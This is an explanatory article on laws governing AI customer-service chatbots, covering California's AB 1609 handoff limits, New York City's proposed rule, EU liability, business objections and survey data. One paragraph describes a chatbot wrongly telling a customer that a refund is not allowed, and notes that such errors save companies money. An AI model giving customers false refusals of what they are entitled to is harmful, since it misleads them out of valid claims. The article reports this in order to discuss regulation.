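Traders in the EU are also fully responsible for what their chatbots tell consumers, according to Inside Privacy. A false answer to one customer can be enough for a breach, as in the Hungarian cable case. New York City's agencies stated in September that a business can't escape responsibility for a deceptive statement just because a chatbot generated it. The October proposal would go further and rule out the use of technology as a defence to any violation the consumer department enforces.

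These rules deal well with a promise that the company later breaks, because the customer has a reason to complain, but less well with a wrong refusal. If the shop's policy did allow 30 days and the chatbot told Ruth that it didn't, she might believe it and never claim, even though the shop would be equally liable. Wrong refusals also save a company money, while wrong promises cost it money, so a company that learns of errors only from complaints and unexpected costs will tend to correct the promises first. Testing a chatbot with made-up refund requests, as the New Zealand guidance would encourage, can find both kinds of error.

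### Business objections

Companies object most to paying for staff. In May, CalChamber told legislators that AB 1609 would impose significant operating and compliance costs and could make customer service worse. The trade group InternetWorks warned of higher prices or fewer services. Its members said that offering a chatbot to even a few users could require a company to provide human support to everyone, so companies might go back to static help pages.

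Supporters answer that automation already takes up customers' time. In its analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee accepts that a chatbot saves a company money but argues that it wastes customers' time on problems a person could solve in five minutes. Brinsa quotes a commenter on New York's proposal who would rather sit in traffic for three hours than return a pharmacy's call, because leaving a message took more than four minutes of shouting at an AI phone system. The commenter wanted only a voicemail inbox, which costs very little.

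The strongest supporters of the California law also have an interest in it. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include call centre staff, sponsored the law, and most of its other supporters were unions too. In New York the pressure came more from consumer advocates. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) reports that the city cited research by that group and by Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy.

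Another argument is that chatbots handle simple questions well. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who authored the California bill, agrees that automated systems deal efficiently with routine requests, but argues that they often struggle when a case needs judgment or flexibility. A 2023 Gartner survey cited in New York's draft supports this distinction. Customers who used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17%. Current chatbots are much more capable, so the success rates may well be higher now. The gap between easy and hard cases could remain, because resolving a dispute often depends on what a company lets its chatbot do.

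Neither California's law nor New York's proposal prevents a chatbot from answering first. The cost depends on how many people ask for a human straight away, which could be a lot. In one company's survey of 594 consumers, quoted in the Senate analysis, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. But only about 13% of all respondents said they would wait 11 minutes or more. A 15-minute queue would therefore deter most of them, and few would choose it over a chatbot that solved their problem at once.

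Software companies are already adapting. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a person into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes transfers cheaper for Zendesk's customers, though they still have to pay the staff who take over.

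Some objections have already changed the law. In March, Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised a version that gave companies five minutes to connect a customer and capped total hold time at ten minutes. In April, CalChamber complained that the bill also covered free services. The final law raises the limits to 15 minutes for connecting a customer and an hour for total hold time, allows appointments and excludes free services. The negotiations also removed a provision that would have let customers choose between text, email and phone, which was in an earlier version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed.

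Businesses that operate nationally also dislike having different rules in every state and city. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, raised this objection for the US Chamber of Commerce against a separate set of AI bills in New York's city council. He also argued that broad definitions of "chatbot" could cover routine customer service tools. A national rule would solve the problem, but federal attempts have failed so far. In 2025, two senators proposed requiring call centre agents to disclose whether they were AI and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request. Their proposal would have been stricter than California's law in some ways.

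InternetWorks also predicts that time limits will push staff to end calls quickly instead of solving problems. This is plausible, because call centres respond to whatever their managers measure, and California's law measures only waiting time. New York's 72-hour count could help test the prediction. If hurried staff left problems unsolved, more customers would have to start again with the chatbot, and the count would rise.
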